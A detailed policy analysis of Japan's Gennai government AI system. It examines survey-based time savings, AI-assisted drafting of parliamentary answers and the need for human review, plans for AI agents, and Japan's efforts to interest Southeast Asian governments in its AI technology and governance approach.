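| 5 to 10 hours saved | 5.2% | 7.5 | 0.39 |
| 3 to 5 hours saved | 10.9% | 4 | 0.44 |
| 1 to 3 hours saved | 35.1% | 2 | 0.70 |
| Little change, under 1 hour either way | 34.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Don't know | 10.2% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 3 hours added | 0.6% | −2 | −0.01 |
| 3 hours or more added | 0.1% | −3 | −0.003 |
| **Average** | | | **1.83** |

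The agency's arithmetic is sound, and some of its choices are cautious, such as counting "don't know" as no saving and capping the highest answers at ten hours. The midpoints are a bigger source of uncertainty. The average would be about 1.2 hours if everyone who reported a saving was at the bottom of their range, and about 2.4 hours if they were all at the top, with the highest group still capped at ten.

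The average also depends heavily on the 8.4% (about 260 people) who reported saving five hours or more, since they account for nearly two-fifths of it. If they overestimated, the true average is noticeably lower. The median weekly user is near the lower end of the group that reported saving one to three hours.

### What the savings would add up to

An estimate of about 329,000 hours saved a week, found by multiplying 1.83 hours by 180,000 officials, is unreliable because it assumes that officials who never open Gennai save as much time as those who use it every day. The table compares this figure with estimates based on more defensible assumptions. The last column converts hours into full-time posts, using the standard Japanese civil service week of 38 hours and 45 minutes.

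| Assumption | Officials saving time | Hours a week | Equivalent full-time posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the weekly users who answered | 3,078 | 5,600 | 145 |
| 30% use it weekly, roughly as at the Digital Agency in 2025 | 54,000 | 99,000 | 2,550 |
| 48% use it weekly, as in the survey | 86,000 | 157,000 | 4,060 |
| All officials covered | 180,000 | 329,000 | 8,500 |

The two middle rows still depend on all 180,000 officials having access and on the reported savings being real. They also exclude any time saved by occasional users, which is probably small. If officials who used Gennai less than once a week saved nothing, the average saving across all respondents would be about 52 minutes a week instead of 110.

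Even so, Gennai could justify its budget by saving far less time than this. Suppose an hour of an official's time costs the state 3,000 yen, an assumed round figure. The 4.4 billion yen would then pay for about 1.47 million hours. To save that many hours over the 44 weeks from the end of May 2026 to the end of March 2027, 86,000 weekly users would each have to save about 23 minutes per week, around a fifth of what they reported. If cloud services and model fees doubled the cost, each user would have to save about 47 minutes per week.

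This makes it plausible, but does not prove, that Gennai is good value. Saved time has no value to the public if officials don't put it to use. The agency reports that some officials used theirs to examine questions more deeply or to take on neglected work, which would be a benefit, though a hard one to price. The budget also leaves out the cost of the time officials spend learning to use Gennai.

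### Why the estimates need a comparison group

Officials know whether they like a tool, what they use it for and what annoys them about it, so the survey results on training and accuracy are useful. It is much harder for them to know how long last week's work would have taken without Gennai, because they didn't also do that work without it.

People tend to remember the report that took ten minutes instead of two hours and forget the half-hour they spent checking a doubtful reference. Workloads also change for other reasons, so an official might credit Gennai for a quieter week if a busy period in parliament ended just before the survey. Weekly users also chose to use Gennai that often. They probably had more suitable tasks and more skill than their colleagues, so giving their colleagues the same tool would not save as much time.

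A comparison group would solve most of these problems, and the staged rollout gave the agency a way to create one. For a few weeks in the summer, some offices had Gennai while others were waiting for it. If the agency had chosen the order at random, it could have given both groups the same tasks and compared how long they took and how good the work was. Instead, it rolled Gennai out ministry by ministry, which was easier to administer, and there is no sign that it published such a comparison.

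### What happened when Britain measured the work

Two British trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, in late 2024 show how much the method matters. The Government Digital Service, which runs shared technology for the British government, asked participants in a trial of 20,000 civil servants how much time they had saved. In June 2025 it reported an average of 26 minutes a day. That is 130 minutes over a five-day week, similar to the 110 minutes in Japan, and both figures come from participants' own estimates.

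The Department for Business and Trade looked more closely at a trial with 1,000 Copilot licences. Its evaluation, published in August 2025, found that 72% of users were satisfied, almost exactly the Japanese figure. The department also watched people with and without Copilot do the same kinds of task. Copilot users summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better, although they saved very little time on emails. They made slides faster but worse, and they were slower and less accurate when analysing data in Excel, even though some users had reported saving time on data analysis. The department found no good evidence that Copilot had made it more productive overall.

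The observed tasks involved few people, and the models of late 2024 were far weaker than those in Gennai, so the Excel result in particular may be out of date. The department's findings are therefore poor evidence that Gennai fails to save time, but better evidence that users can be highly satisfied and sincerely report saving time even when results on actual work are mixed.

### What the second survey could add

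The Digital Agency plans another survey around January 2027 to see what changed after it introduced AI agents on 20 October, and will use the results in its overall assessment of the trial. The first survey ended a month before the agents were introduced, so it does not cover them. Agents are the most ambitious part of Gennai and potentially the most expensive.

In the meantime, the agency is offering basic training to officials who have not registered or rarely use the system. Regular users had asked for examples of good uses and advice on writing instructions. The agency is relying partly on the agent tools to improve accuracy, as they let officials see the web addresses and files behind an answer. The tools also accept files of several hundred megabytes. In 2025, staff had asked for a limit of 20 or 30 megabytes.

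The average time saved per weekly user could fall even if Gennai saves more time overall. Suppose training raises the share of officials who use it weekly from 48% to 65%, and the new users save half an hour each. The average would fall from 1.83 to about 1.5 hours, while the total for every 100 officials would rise from 88 to 96 hours. The agency should therefore publish the total as well as the average. It would also help to survey the same people again, since a change could otherwise just mean that different officials replied.

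### What a buyer abroad could infer

A foreign government can reasonably conclude that Gennai works at scale. The agency has run it for at least 100,000 officials, and thousands of them have found it useful enough to use every week. The foreign government could also expect to spend a good deal on training, because even after KDDI's support and the agency's guide, the main reason officials gave for not using Gennai was that they didn't know how.

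It would be a mistake to use the 1.83-hour figure in a business case. A ministry with 5,000 staff might have about 2,400 weekly users if it matched the Japanese survey, but its officials would have different tasks and documents, and possibly a different model. The survey also doesn't show whether Gennai is better than a commercial assistant, because nobody gave officials both and compared the results. The 994 officials who preferred another service are weak evidence that Gennai may not be better for some work.

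A ministry considering Gennai could learn more from a small trial of its own. It might select 1,000 officials, give a randomly chosen half access to Gennai for two months, and have both halves complete a few ordinary tasks, such as summarising a long report and answering a complaint. Assessors who did not know which officials had used Gennai would grade the results. If the ministry already had a commercial assistant, the half without Gennai should keep using it, because the ministry would be choosing between the two.

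The Digital Agency already records how often officials use Gennai, and in 2025 it published the figures for its own staff by week and rank. Japan could make its evidence more useful with little extra work by publishing the same figures for all 39 bodies, which would show a prospective buyer whether officials keep using the system after the first few months.

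## Can officials rely on Gennai for parliamentary answers and other consequential work?

Officials can use Gennai to find past statements and write a first draft of a minister's answer in the Diet, but they cannot count on the draft being correct. The Digital Agency tells them it does not guarantee accuracy. In late October 2026 the agency released a prototype tool for this work, but no figures on how often its drafts are wrong had appeared by early December. The quality of the answers therefore depends on officials, often working late at night, who check them.

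### Why the work runs so late

Members of the Diet give notice of their questions before a sitting. Officials often meet the member to find out what a question is really about, then search for earlier government statements, write an answer and clear it with the other offices concerned. According to CDO Magazine, a trade publication for data executives, officials traditionally write several versions of each answer to cover possible follow-up questions.

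The Cabinet Bureau of Personnel Affairs, which manages the civil service, times officials' work on parliamentary answers. 日本時事新聞's *国会答弁の原案、AIが作成支援 デジタル庁が源内で試行開始 来年1月の通常国会で本格提供* (2026) gives the latest results, which cover 26 ministries and agencies from 27 February to 7 April 2026. On an average committee day, officials could not start on the last answer until 6:28 p.m. and finished the whole set at 1:27 a.m.

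Only 101 of the 1,585 question notices (6.4%) came after 6 p.m. on the day before the sitting. In the previous year's survey, the bureau's *令和７年国会対応業務に関する調査 結果* (2025), about half came at least two days ahead. But one late question can keep an office open, and even when a question comes early, officials usually have to talk to the member before they can write an answer.

The timings also give a rough idea of how much officials could gain from faster drafting. In late 2022, they finished at 2:56 a.m. on average, according to the bureau's *国会対応業務に関する実態調査 結果* (2023). By 2026 they were finishing 89 minutes earlier, but 86 of those minutes came from an earlier start. The time between start and finish hardly changed, at about seven hours. Gennai can't make members send their questions sooner. If it cut the seven hours to five, the average finish would still be 11:27 p.m.

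Some of the burden comes from the Diet's practices. In July 2026, a cross-party study group on AI and democracy complained in *立法府機能強化に向けた提言* that the Diet still prints huge amounts of paper and shares information by telephone and fax. Some local assemblies already share notices of questions through a cloud system.

### From question to answer

Gennai's older applications could search past answers. The new tool, which NTT Docomo Business is developing for the agency, covers most of the job.

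| Stage | What the tool does | What officials and the minister do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the question | Sets out the main points and what the member wants to know | Check this against the notice |
| Meeting the member | Suggests points to clarify about the question's purpose and background | Hold the conversation |
| Finding evidence | Searches and sorts a library of past answers and prepared questions | Add documents to the library |
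| Drafting | Produces one or more drafts to suit the speaker, the committee and the level of detail | Choose a draft and rewrite it |
| Checking | Suggests follow-up questions and looks for contradictions with past answers and reference material | Compare the text with its sources |
| Clearance | Nothing | Agree the text with other ministries and approve it internally |
| Delivery | Nothing | The minister gives the answer and takes responsibility for it |

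The agency has demonstrated the search step with one of the older applications. In the Digital Agency's *[Explanation of Government AI GENAI App] Investigation and analysis of parliamentary answers* (2026), an official asks whether a baby's My Number card, the national ID card, needs a photograph. The application adds related terms such as "under 1 year old", searches the Diet's minutes and ranks the results by relevance. Its answer is that only infants under one need no photograph. A plain search for "baby" could have missed that. But a relevance score of 90% doesn't mean a statement is 90% likely to be true, and an answer from before a rule change might score just as well.

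According to *AI App Aids Japan Govt Workers to Draft Parliamentary Answers*, the new tool produces several drafts within minutes. Officials can pick a "policy explanation" mode or a "political judgment" mode that reflects political considerations. The second mode is in tension with the agency's assurance that policy judgments remain with officials, because although officials still choose the text, the model has already tailored the drafts to a political purpose.

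The contradiction check can stop a minister from accidentally reversing a position, but it is much less useful when the earlier answer was wrong. Officials can also save finished answers in the library, so an undetected mistake may reappear as evidence in a later session.

Officials won't be able to use Gennai for some questions. According to the Digital Agency's August slides, they can't enter data above level 2, the middle confidentiality grade, although CDO Magazine describes Gennai as authorised to use certain highly confidential data. An official preparing an answer about a military operation may need documents that she can't enter.

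### The prototype and its evaluation

The Digital Agency dates the prototype's release to 30 October 2026, as does News On Japan's *Japan Introduces AI to Reduce Civil Servants' Workloads*, which draws on a Kyodo report. AiSeek's *Digital Agency offers prototype AI tool to help draft Diet answers* (2026) gives 29 October, probably because of a time-zone error. The Japanese version of AiSeek's summary gives the time of the agency's notice as 11:48 p.m. on the 29th, which would be the next morning in Tokyo if that time is in UTC.

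The agency recruited 102 officials from 16 ministries and agencies, all experienced in this work, to evaluate the tool during development. They commented on the layout, ease of use and missing functions, and the developers have acted on some of their suggestions. In July, 39 junior officials from 15 ministries also attended a three-day workshop. In an agency survey of evaluators who had tried the prototype, about 80% of respondents said they wanted to use it. Given their experience, that is a good sign for the design, but it does not measure whether the drafts were correct.

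The agency is now testing the prototype on real questions in the Diet's extraordinary session, which opened on 5 October and is due to end on 12 December. It is examining the tool's effectiveness, ease of use and quality of output, though it is unclear how the agency will score quality. It plans a full rollout in the ordinary session from January 2027, which leaves only a few weeks to study the results and fix problems. An ordinary session lasts 150 days, so officials will need someone to maintain the tool well after the development project ends in March.

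The personnel bureau has said it will keep timing Diet work. These times could be a better measure than a satisfaction survey because they do not depend on officials' impressions. Small changes would prove little, however, because the average time from start to finish has varied between 6 hours 30 minutes and 7 hours 16 minutes since 2022.

### The dispute over AI in the Diet

Jiji Press's *Japan Govt to Use AI to Help Draft Parliamentary Responses* reports that Matsumoto, the digital minister until the autumn, told the upper house's Budget Committee on 3 April that the government would use AI to help draft answers. He added, "I want to be among the first to use it."

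In May, Mizuho Umemura of Sanseito, a right-wing populist party, asked in a plenary session of the upper house how much AI had eased officials' work and how much they had used it for that day's answer. She also warned against hackneyed language. Matsumoto replied that Gennai had drafted the answer he was giving, according to Digital Today, a South Korean technology site citing Japanese coverage. He could not put a number on AI's share of the work, but said that staff draft with Gennai and check the facts before he reviews and approves the result.

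He also argued that AI would make answers less formulaic, because staff who drafted faster would have more time to examine the content. This is possible, but the government wants officials to go home earlier too, which would leave less of the saved time for that work. Drafts based on past answers will tend to repeat familiar wording. Some of that repetition is deliberate, since members may think a new phrase means a new policy.

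A newspaper editorial criticised the practice on 31 May. SendTech Times' *Japan’s Gennai AI Push Tests Public-Sector Guardrails For Diet Answers* does not name the newspaper and describes the editorial mainly through Matsumoto's reply at a 2 June press conference. He welcomed the editorial's call for members to submit questions earlier, saying that some arrived at six or seven in the evening. He also agreed that debate would lose its meaning if both the questioner and the minister relied on AI.

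Matsumoto defended Gennai by saying that it does not work from the internet alone, that staff revise its output, and that he speaks in his own words in committee. In plenary sessions, though, ministers read out prepared answers. He promised only to avoid using AI text unchanged "as far as possible", and said that any such text would need even closer checking. Under the agency's firmer guidance for the prototype, officials should not, as a rule, adopt a draft as it stands, and they should compare it with the source documents, past answers and government policy.

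Civil servants wrote ministers' answers long before AI, and ministers took responsibility for them, so in that sense Matsumoto is right that Gennai changes little. The stronger worry is that officials who correct a fluent draft may not master the subject as they would have to if they wrote the answer from scratch. This could show in committee, when a member asks an unexpected question and the minister turns to officials for help.

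### What human review can catch

Review is good at catching some mistakes. An official who checks the minutes will notice an invented quotation, and a specialist will usually spot a wrong figure in her own field. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing in the draft points to a statement that the search missed.

AI tools can still give false answers when they search documents first. Magesh, Surani, Dahl and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested commercial legal research tools that retrieve sources before answering, as Gennai's do. The tools gave false answers, or cited sources that did not support them, on 17% to 33% of the questions. Those tools used older models, so Gennai may well do better, but inaccuracy was still its weekly users' main complaint in the 2026 survey.

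People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali, Khawaja and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. One group received sound advice from a model, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. The group given errors had diagnostic scores of about 73%, compared with 85% for the other group. Checking a minister's answer is different from diagnosing a patient, but both require an expert with limited time to judge plausible text that is sometimes wrong.

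Lee, Sarkar, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2025) found something similar when they surveyed 319 office workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its work, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported thinking more critically. This is weaker evidence than the trial because it relies on people's descriptions of their own thinking. But it suggests that a junior official new to a policy area is a riskier reviewer than one who has handled it for years, which is a concern in a civil service that rotates its staff.

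Several layers of review can also miss the same errors. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report on the country's welfare system. The firm had used a language model, and the report cited nonexistent works and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. An academic noticed the errors after the government had published the report.

Small differences in how well officials check drafts can let many more errors through over a session. Suppose 5% of drafts contained a serious error and reviewers caught nine in ten of them. Across the 1,585 questions in the 2026 timing survey, about eight errors would get through. If tired officials caught only seven in ten, about 24 would. These rates are invented for illustration, and officials also make mistakes without AI. The Digital Agency could estimate the real catch rates by planting errors in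 practice drafts and counting how many of the errors officials find in the afternoon and at midnight.

### Agents in more than 500 tasks

The Diet tool is part of a larger plan. *Japan to Introduce Autonomous AI in 500 Central Government Tasks This Year* (Seo, 2026) relayed a report in the *Nikkei*, Japan's main business newspaper, that the government would add AI agents to Gennai by the end of 2026. The *Nikkei* expected officials to use them for more than 500 tasks, including budget requests, procurement plans, policy planning and application processing. Agents might also help detect subsidy fraud and duplicate claims.

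The figure of 500 is less firm than the headline implies, because Seo goes on to describe more than 500 applications as a long-term expectation. The plan was to start at the Digital Agency before moving to other ministries. The agency's May slides set a broader aim, that all officials should become makers of AI. By September, 日本時事新聞 was reporting an estimate of 10,000 to several tens of thousands of skills across the government. With that many, nobody could examine each one as closely as the 102 evaluators have examined the Diet tool.

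Some of these tasks may also be riskier than parliamentary answers, because fewer people may see a mistake. A minister's false statement is public, and the opposition has an incentive to look for it. If an agent wrongly marks a small company's subsidy claim as a duplicate, the official handling the claim and perhaps her supervisor may be the only people who see the mark. The company would learn that its claim had been refused, but possibly not why. Seo also reports that agents would automatically update information such as bidding standards and the criteria for evaluating projects. An official should approve each change, since one wrong criterion would affect every later case.

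The government planned to consider defences against malicious instructions, including a filter for suspicious requests, and to prepare an "AI Governance Action Plan" around the summer of 2026. The Gennai Standards, which followed in October, address many of the same issues but largely leave officials and their ministries to judge when an agent's work needs human review.

### Who answers for mistakes

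Under the government's May 2025 guideline, each ministry's Chief AI Officer oversees its use of generative AI and the risks involved. To decide whether a planned use is high-risk, a ministry considers who will use the system, what work it will do, whether it will handle confidential or personal information, and whether an official will judge the output before anyone acts on it. The Digital Agency's advisory board can advise on difficult cases. This test suits systems that a ministry buys or commissions better than agents that an official builds in an afternoon.

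The Digital Agency has seen a related weakness in ordinary IT projects. In June 2026, it told ministries in *各府省庁AX/DXの更なる効果発現に向けた依頼事項について* (2026) that the section in charge of a single system could not adequately assess data, security and working methods on its own. It asked them to strengthen their central project offices so that specialists could help before a section placed an order. An official who builds her own agent places no order, so her ministry would need to have a specialist review the agent at some other point.

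The public record of incidents is short. Ministries had reported no harm from generative AI by the end of 2025, but only the Digital Agency was using Gennai then. Press accounts of the Diet tool mention no leak and no false answer in the chamber, but they date from the tool's first week. It is not known whether any of the faulty output that users complained about made it into a final document.

### What a foreign user would have to supply

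The most important safeguards for the Diet tool are outside the software. Japan keeps searchable minutes of its parliament, so officials can check a draft against past answers. Members also give notice of their questions, which gives officials a little time to check. In a parliament where members ask questions without notice, the tool would have little use except to prepare ministers for likely topics.

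Another government would also need people to check its drafts. Japan's clearance process is slow and exhausting, but it puts a draft in front of several people who know the subject and may disagree. In a small ministry, one adviser might generate the answer and hand it straight to the minister. Even with a translation of the Gennai Standards, the ministry would still have to name a second reviewer, give them enough time, and let them send an answer back even when the minister was waiting.

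Someone must also have the authority to suspend the tool after a serious error, investigate what happened and tell other ministries. Japan can draw on its Chief AI Officers, the Digital Agency and the AI Safety Institute for this. It also has members of parliament like Umemura, who can publicly ask a minister who wrote his answer, and newspapers that criticise the practice. A government without such checks would do better to use Gennai only to search its records at first and leave the writing to officials.

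## Why is Japan looking to Southeast Asia?

Japan wants customers for its technology companies, and Southeast Asia is a large, growing market where about 10,000 Japanese companies already operate. Japan also wants partners in writing rules for AI, and it wants to depend less on American and Chinese suppliers. The government has set out these reasons in several plans and agreements since 2025. The published agreements with Southeast Asia help explain why Digital Minister Matsumoto might have wanted to offer Gennai there, but they do not mention the system or explain how Japan would offer it.

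### A market for Japanese companies

Japan buys far more digital services from abroad than it sells. In 2024 the gap was 6.7 trillion yen, according to 内閣官房's *第1回デジタル関連産業のグローバル化促進のための関係閣僚会議 議事要旨* (2025), the minutes of a June 2025 ministers' meeting on digital exports. Most of the money goes on online advertising, cloud services and software licences. The gap more than cancelled out Japan's surpluses from tourism and industrial property such as patents. Yoshimasa Hayashi, then chief cabinet secretary, told the meeting that Japan had made its mark by exporting goods and now had to shift towards supplying digital services.

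Masaaki Taira, Matsumoto's predecessor, described the government's AI system at the same meeting, but only as a tool for Japanese officials. He said it ran on foreign models and that he was considering Japanese ones. Because the meeting was about digital exports, his description suggests the government may not yet have been thinking of exporting the system.

Gennai's free code would do little to close the gap in digital trade, because a foreign government could run it without paying any Japanese company.

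In Tuoi Tre News' *Japan backs ASEAN's needs-driven AI initiative* (2026), Jiji Press commentator Akio Yaita explains Japan's interest in the region. ASEAN's 11 members have a combined economy of $4 trillion, which should overtake Japan's in 2027. One estimate puts the region's AI market at $17.2 billion in 2033, nearly four times its size in 2024, but it covers all kinds of AI, so it is a poor guide to what governments would spend on a system for their officials.

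### Security and influence

By July 2026, the United States had restricted access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. According to the Kyodo report in the South China Morning Post, this was a reminder of the risks of relying on foreign AI, and fear of such curbs had pushed Japan to promote its own technology to Asian partners. Neither model was on Gennai's published lists, but Japan's policy of AI sovereignty is partly a response to the danger of an American cut-off, and the restriction makes that danger a more practical concern.

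Working with other countries cannot remove this risk quickly, but it could give Japanese developers more customers, and so more money to improve their models. It could also give each partner another supplier if an American or Chinese company withdrew.

Japan also wants more influence over how the world governs AI. In the Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), the government promised to build an international network of trustworthy AI "under Japan's leadership" and to host an AI summit soon. The government also shares the ruling party's aim of making Japan "indispensable" to the AI industry through semiconductors, data centres and materials.

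### The four pillars of the Co-Creation Initiative

Prime Minister Takaichi proposed the Japan–ASEAN AI Co-Creation Initiative at a summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. The foreign, communications and economy ministries openly stated what each side should gain in a one-page outline, 外務省・総務省・経済産業省's *日ASEAN・AI共創イニシアティブ* (2025). Japan would help ASEAN countries become more autonomous in AI, while Japanese companies would expand abroad and bring some of ASEAN's growth into Japan's economy.

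The table lists the initiative's four pillars. The last column suggests where Gennai could fit, although the ministries did not make that connection.

| Pillar | What Japan proposed | Where Gennai could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Creating AI solutions together | A platform for tackling social problems, and projects with companies through JICA, Japan's aid agency | A pilot in one ministry |
| Institutions and governance | Help with AI strategies and laws, and closer cooperation through the Hiroshima AI Process | The Gennai Standards as a sample set of rules for officials |
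| People and skills | Training and job matching for people who develop and run AI, and cooperation on safety, including cybersecurity | Training for the engineers who would run the published code |
| Foundations | Research on models suited to local languages and cultures, and help with linking data | A local-language model connected to Gennai's applications |

The Digital Agency, which developed Gennai, was not one of the three ministries behind the initiative, so a Gennai project under any of the pillars would require it to work with ministries that have their own budgets and priorities. The second AI Basic Plan made this somewhat easier in July 2026 by giving the agency partial responsibility for helping Japan's AI industry expand overseas, with the foreign ministry in the lead. This is the closest official link between the agency and the export policy, but the plan's export measures do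 not mention Gennai, and its measures for Gennai concern Japan's central and local governments.

### From Hanoi to Manila

Japan and ASEAN's digital ministers met in Hanoi on 15 January 2026. Hayashi, by then Japan's communications minister, proposed a joint statement on safe, secure and trustworthy AI and a work plan for the year, and the ministers accepted both. The statement was the two sides' first on digital matters, according to 総務省's *令和8年版 情報通信白書* (2026), the communications ministry's annual white paper.

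The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *ASEAN-Japan Digital Work Plan 2026* (2026) summarises the statement's 16 points. The ministers agreed to strengthen the Co-Creation Initiative, develop models that respect each country's language and values, and cooperate on AI laws, safety tests and infrastructure. They also promised to transfer technology, train young developers and encourage a fair distribution of AI's benefits across ASEAN. The central idea is that each country should have its own AI developers, data and users, connected to a wider international system. The summary gives no budget, and most of the points begin with verbs such as "cooperate", "promote" and "explore".

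The work plan is more concrete, and the ministry wrote it with Japanese companies' overseas expansion in mind. It covers AI and digital policy, cybersecurity, digital infrastructure, and funding and meetings. One AI item calls for sharing best practices and jointly developing solutions to social problems. Japan could present Gennai to ASEAN officials under that item without negotiating a new agreement, but the plan does not propose doing so.

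Takaichi met ASEAN's leaders again in Manila on 17 November 2026. The day before, VOV's *Nhật Bản đề xuất Sáng kiến “Cầu nối châu Á” với ASEAN* (2026) reported that Japan was expected to propose an "Asia Bridge" initiative on advanced technology. At the summit, the two sides launched an AI Safety and Security Partnership to look for ways to address new vulnerabilities created by AI, according to EconoTimes' *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit* (2026). The EconoTimes article, which draws on Japan's foreign ministry and the ASEAN Secretariat, does not mention Gennai or any other AI system for civil servants, although a summit with every ASEAN government, six months after Matsumoto's plan became public, would have been a natural occasion to announce an offer.

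### How a government system could travel

Japan has several channels for bringing a system like Gennai to another government, but none is publicly linked to Gennai. The only known connection between Gennai and Southeast Asian governments is Matsumoto's reported plan, as relayed by Tech Jacks Solutions.

Japan's aid agency, JICA, is probably the most suitable channel for offering Gennai, because it already pays for long projects with governments in the region. Since 2023 it has supported the ASEAN-Japan Cybersecurity Capacity Building Centre, which opened in 2018 and trains government officials through exercises. That support ends in February 2027, several months before a planned new phase that would run from June 2027 to May 2031 and add training in AI security, development and governance. The new phase's dates are provisional and its cost is undecided, but the centre could teach officials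 to run and test a system like Gennai before their governments committed to one.

Joint work on language models began earlier. *Japan to help South-East Asia develop AI* (The Star, July 2024) reported that Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, was about to announce a public-private plan to help train models in local languages. In Hanoi 18 months later, Hayashi and Cambodia's telecommunications minister, Chea Vandeth, agreed to cooperate on a model for Khmer, Cambodia's official language. Yaita calls this an initial step. A good Khmer model would be as useful in another system as in Gennai, so the project does not depend on Gennai or lead to Cambodia adopting it.

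Japanese universities also offer training. At the June 2025 ministers' meeting, Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo described an English version of his laboratory's course on AI and data science, taught at one university in Malaysia and one in Indonesia. He said more than 600 people applied for 200 places, and 95% stayed on the course. Matsuo argued that talented students in many countries leave for the United States, Europe, China or Singapore, while his approach has them work with companies and start new ones at home. Student demand was strong, but a ministry would also need training for officials who have never written code.

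Japan's foreign ministry decided in 2025 to assign an official for AI to each of its 156 embassies and 11 delegations to international organisations, according to Asia News Network's *‘AI officials’ to be assigned to Japan’s embassies to gather information* (2025). These officials collect information about AI in other countries and help Japanese AI companies expand abroad. They could put an interested ministry in touch with the Digital Agency, but could not maintain the agency's software.

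Some channels are too small or have other priorities. Japan has paid $2.1 million into the ASEAN-Japan ICT Fund since 2009, or roughly $125,000 a year. That could pay for a workshop or a study of Gennai, but not for a national installation. Japanese and ASEAN business leaders met in Bangkok on 8 July 2026, and the chairman, Masuo Kuremura, made AI and digital investment one of four priorities. According to *Toward the Realization of a Sustainable and Resilient ASEAN-Japan Economic Community* (2026), a press release reposted by LiveNews.co.nz, he discussed data centres and semiconductors under that priority and called for more concrete projects.

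### The rules that come with the technology

Japan also offers the region a way of governing AI. The international part of this approach is the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 launched in May 2023 under Japan's leadership. By the end of that year, the G7 had agreed on principles for everyone involved in AI, and on further principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced systems. These developers are expected to look for risks before releasing a system, fix weaknesses found afterwards, report incidents, protect personal data and help people identify material made by AI.

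Countries outside the G7 can join the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary network that Japan helped start in 2024. It had 60 members by the end of 2025, including every ASEAN country except Myanmar and Timor-Leste. Japan is also comparing the Hiroshima code with ASEAN's guide to AI governance and ethics, so that a company following one can more easily follow the other.

The code is of limited use to a ministry that only wants to use AI. It covers what the developer of a powerful model should check before release, but not which personnel files a labour ministry's staff may enter into an AI system or who must approve an agent's work. The Gennai Standards and Japan's guideline on buying generative AI deal with such questions more directly.

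Japan's domestic approach is similarly light. *Norms in New Technological Domains*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes it as an agile "soft-law approach" that promotes innovation and systems that work across borders. Under the AI Act of 2025, the government studies risks, issues guidelines, and encourages companies and citizens to act voluntarily. The Cabinet Office calls the next stage "responsible agile governance", in which the government will keep revising its rules as the technology changes, build controls into AI systems, and have organisations make clear who is responsible for what.

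This approach could suit a country that has few AI specialists and does not want a detailed law that soon goes out of date. But guidelines work only if companies and ministries follow them, and a government with little power over a large foreign supplier may want rules it can enforce. Japan also plans to keep reviewing its AI Act and might tighten it, which would leave a country that copied it now with a looser version.

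Japan also faced controversy at home when it loosened its personal data law in 2026. Under the new law, companies can pass personal data to others without the person's consent if the recipients use it only for AI development or similar statistical work. The law also introduced penalties for breaking these conditions. Matsumoto defended the bill in June with his warning about an "AI colony". Some opposition parties feared leaks of the data, which could include medical and criminal records, according to The Star's *At risk of becoming an ‘AI colony’* (2026).

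### Japan's record in the region

The best-documented precedent is Open RAN, a set of standards that lets mobile phone operators combine radio equipment from different makers. Japan has promoted it in Southeast Asia with an argument much like the one for Gennai, that buyers should not be tied to a single supplier. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists its progress with each country as of January 2026.

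| Country | Agreement with Japan | Study or pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | May 2022 | Pilots in fiscal 2021 and 2022 |
| Singapore | July 2022 | None listed |
| Philippines | February 2023 | Study in fiscal 2022, pilots in fiscal 2023, 2024 and 2025 |
| Indonesia | October 2023 | Study in fiscal 2023 |
| Malaysia | November 2023 | None listed |
| Cambodia | December 2023 | Pilot in fiscal 2024 |
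| Vietnam | August 2024 | Study in fiscal 2022 |

Three of the seven countries had reached a pilot. The ministry does not report whether any operator then bought Japanese equipment, how well the networks performed, or why no other pilots followed Thailand's. The list therefore shows that Japan can start projects across the region, but not that they lead to lasting use or sales.

Other projects have also been slow to produce published results. In 2022, a Japanese economy ministry programme selected the consumer goods company Kao to develop a model in Thailand that predicts the spread of mosquito-borne viruses. In April 2026, Yaita wrote that Kao was still working on it. That is a long time in AI, though it may be a reasonable pace for medical research.

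At the June 2025 meeting, Daisuke Okanohara of Preferred Networks, the company behind Gennai's Japanese-English translator, described selling Matlantis abroad. Matlantis, a service the company helped create, uses AI to simulate materials. More than 100 organisations used it, mainly in Japan, and it had won foreign customers such as Hyundai. He said expansion was hard because laws and taxes differ between countries, the company lacked staff for sales and customer support, and few Japanese software start-ups had succeeded abroad and could pass on what they had learned. A company selling services for Gennai would face these problems and would also have to persuade a foreign government to trust it with internal documents.

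### Partnership or export promotion?

Japan and ASEAN formally adopted "co-creation" as a theme in December 2023, when they marked 50 years of ties. Fulcrum's *Japan-ASEAN’s vision for “Co-Creating” AI*, by Angeline Tan of the Institute of Strategic & International Studies in Malaysia and Kei Koga of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, describes the term as a move away from a relationship in which Japan gave aid and Southeast Asia received it. Several ASEAN economies have since grown enough to deal with Japan more equally, and rivalry between the United States and China has given both sides a reason to work together.

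Some people in the region fear relying too much on Chinese technology, and Tan and Koga think Japan could be a more neutral partner. They also value the Khmer project because Cambodia may lack the resources to build a model on its own. But they warn that these efforts are at an early stage and are "no guarantee of AI autonomy".

Southeast Asian governments have asked for much of what Japan says it wants to provide. After the Hanoi meeting, Hayashi said many countries had called for AI that reflects their own languages and cultures and does not rely too heavily on foreign systems. This is a Japanese minister's account of his counterparts' views, but their governments have also publicly supported cooperation. In Manila, Vietnam's prime minister, Le Minh Hung, proposed that ASEAN and Japan build the digital economy together, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Thủ tướng Lê Minh Hưng đề nghị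 ASEAN-Nhật Bản tăng cường* (2026). None of these statements is a request for Gennai.

Partnership and export promotion are compatible when the best supplier for a project is Japanese, but they conflict when a local company could do the work as well for less. For example, hiring a Thai firm to install and maintain Gennai would do more for Thailand's autonomy but less for Japan's exports than hiring a Japanese firm. The Co-Creation Initiative has no rule for such cases. Southeast Asian governments could settle the matter in each contract by choosing the supplier themselves and requiring it to train local staff.

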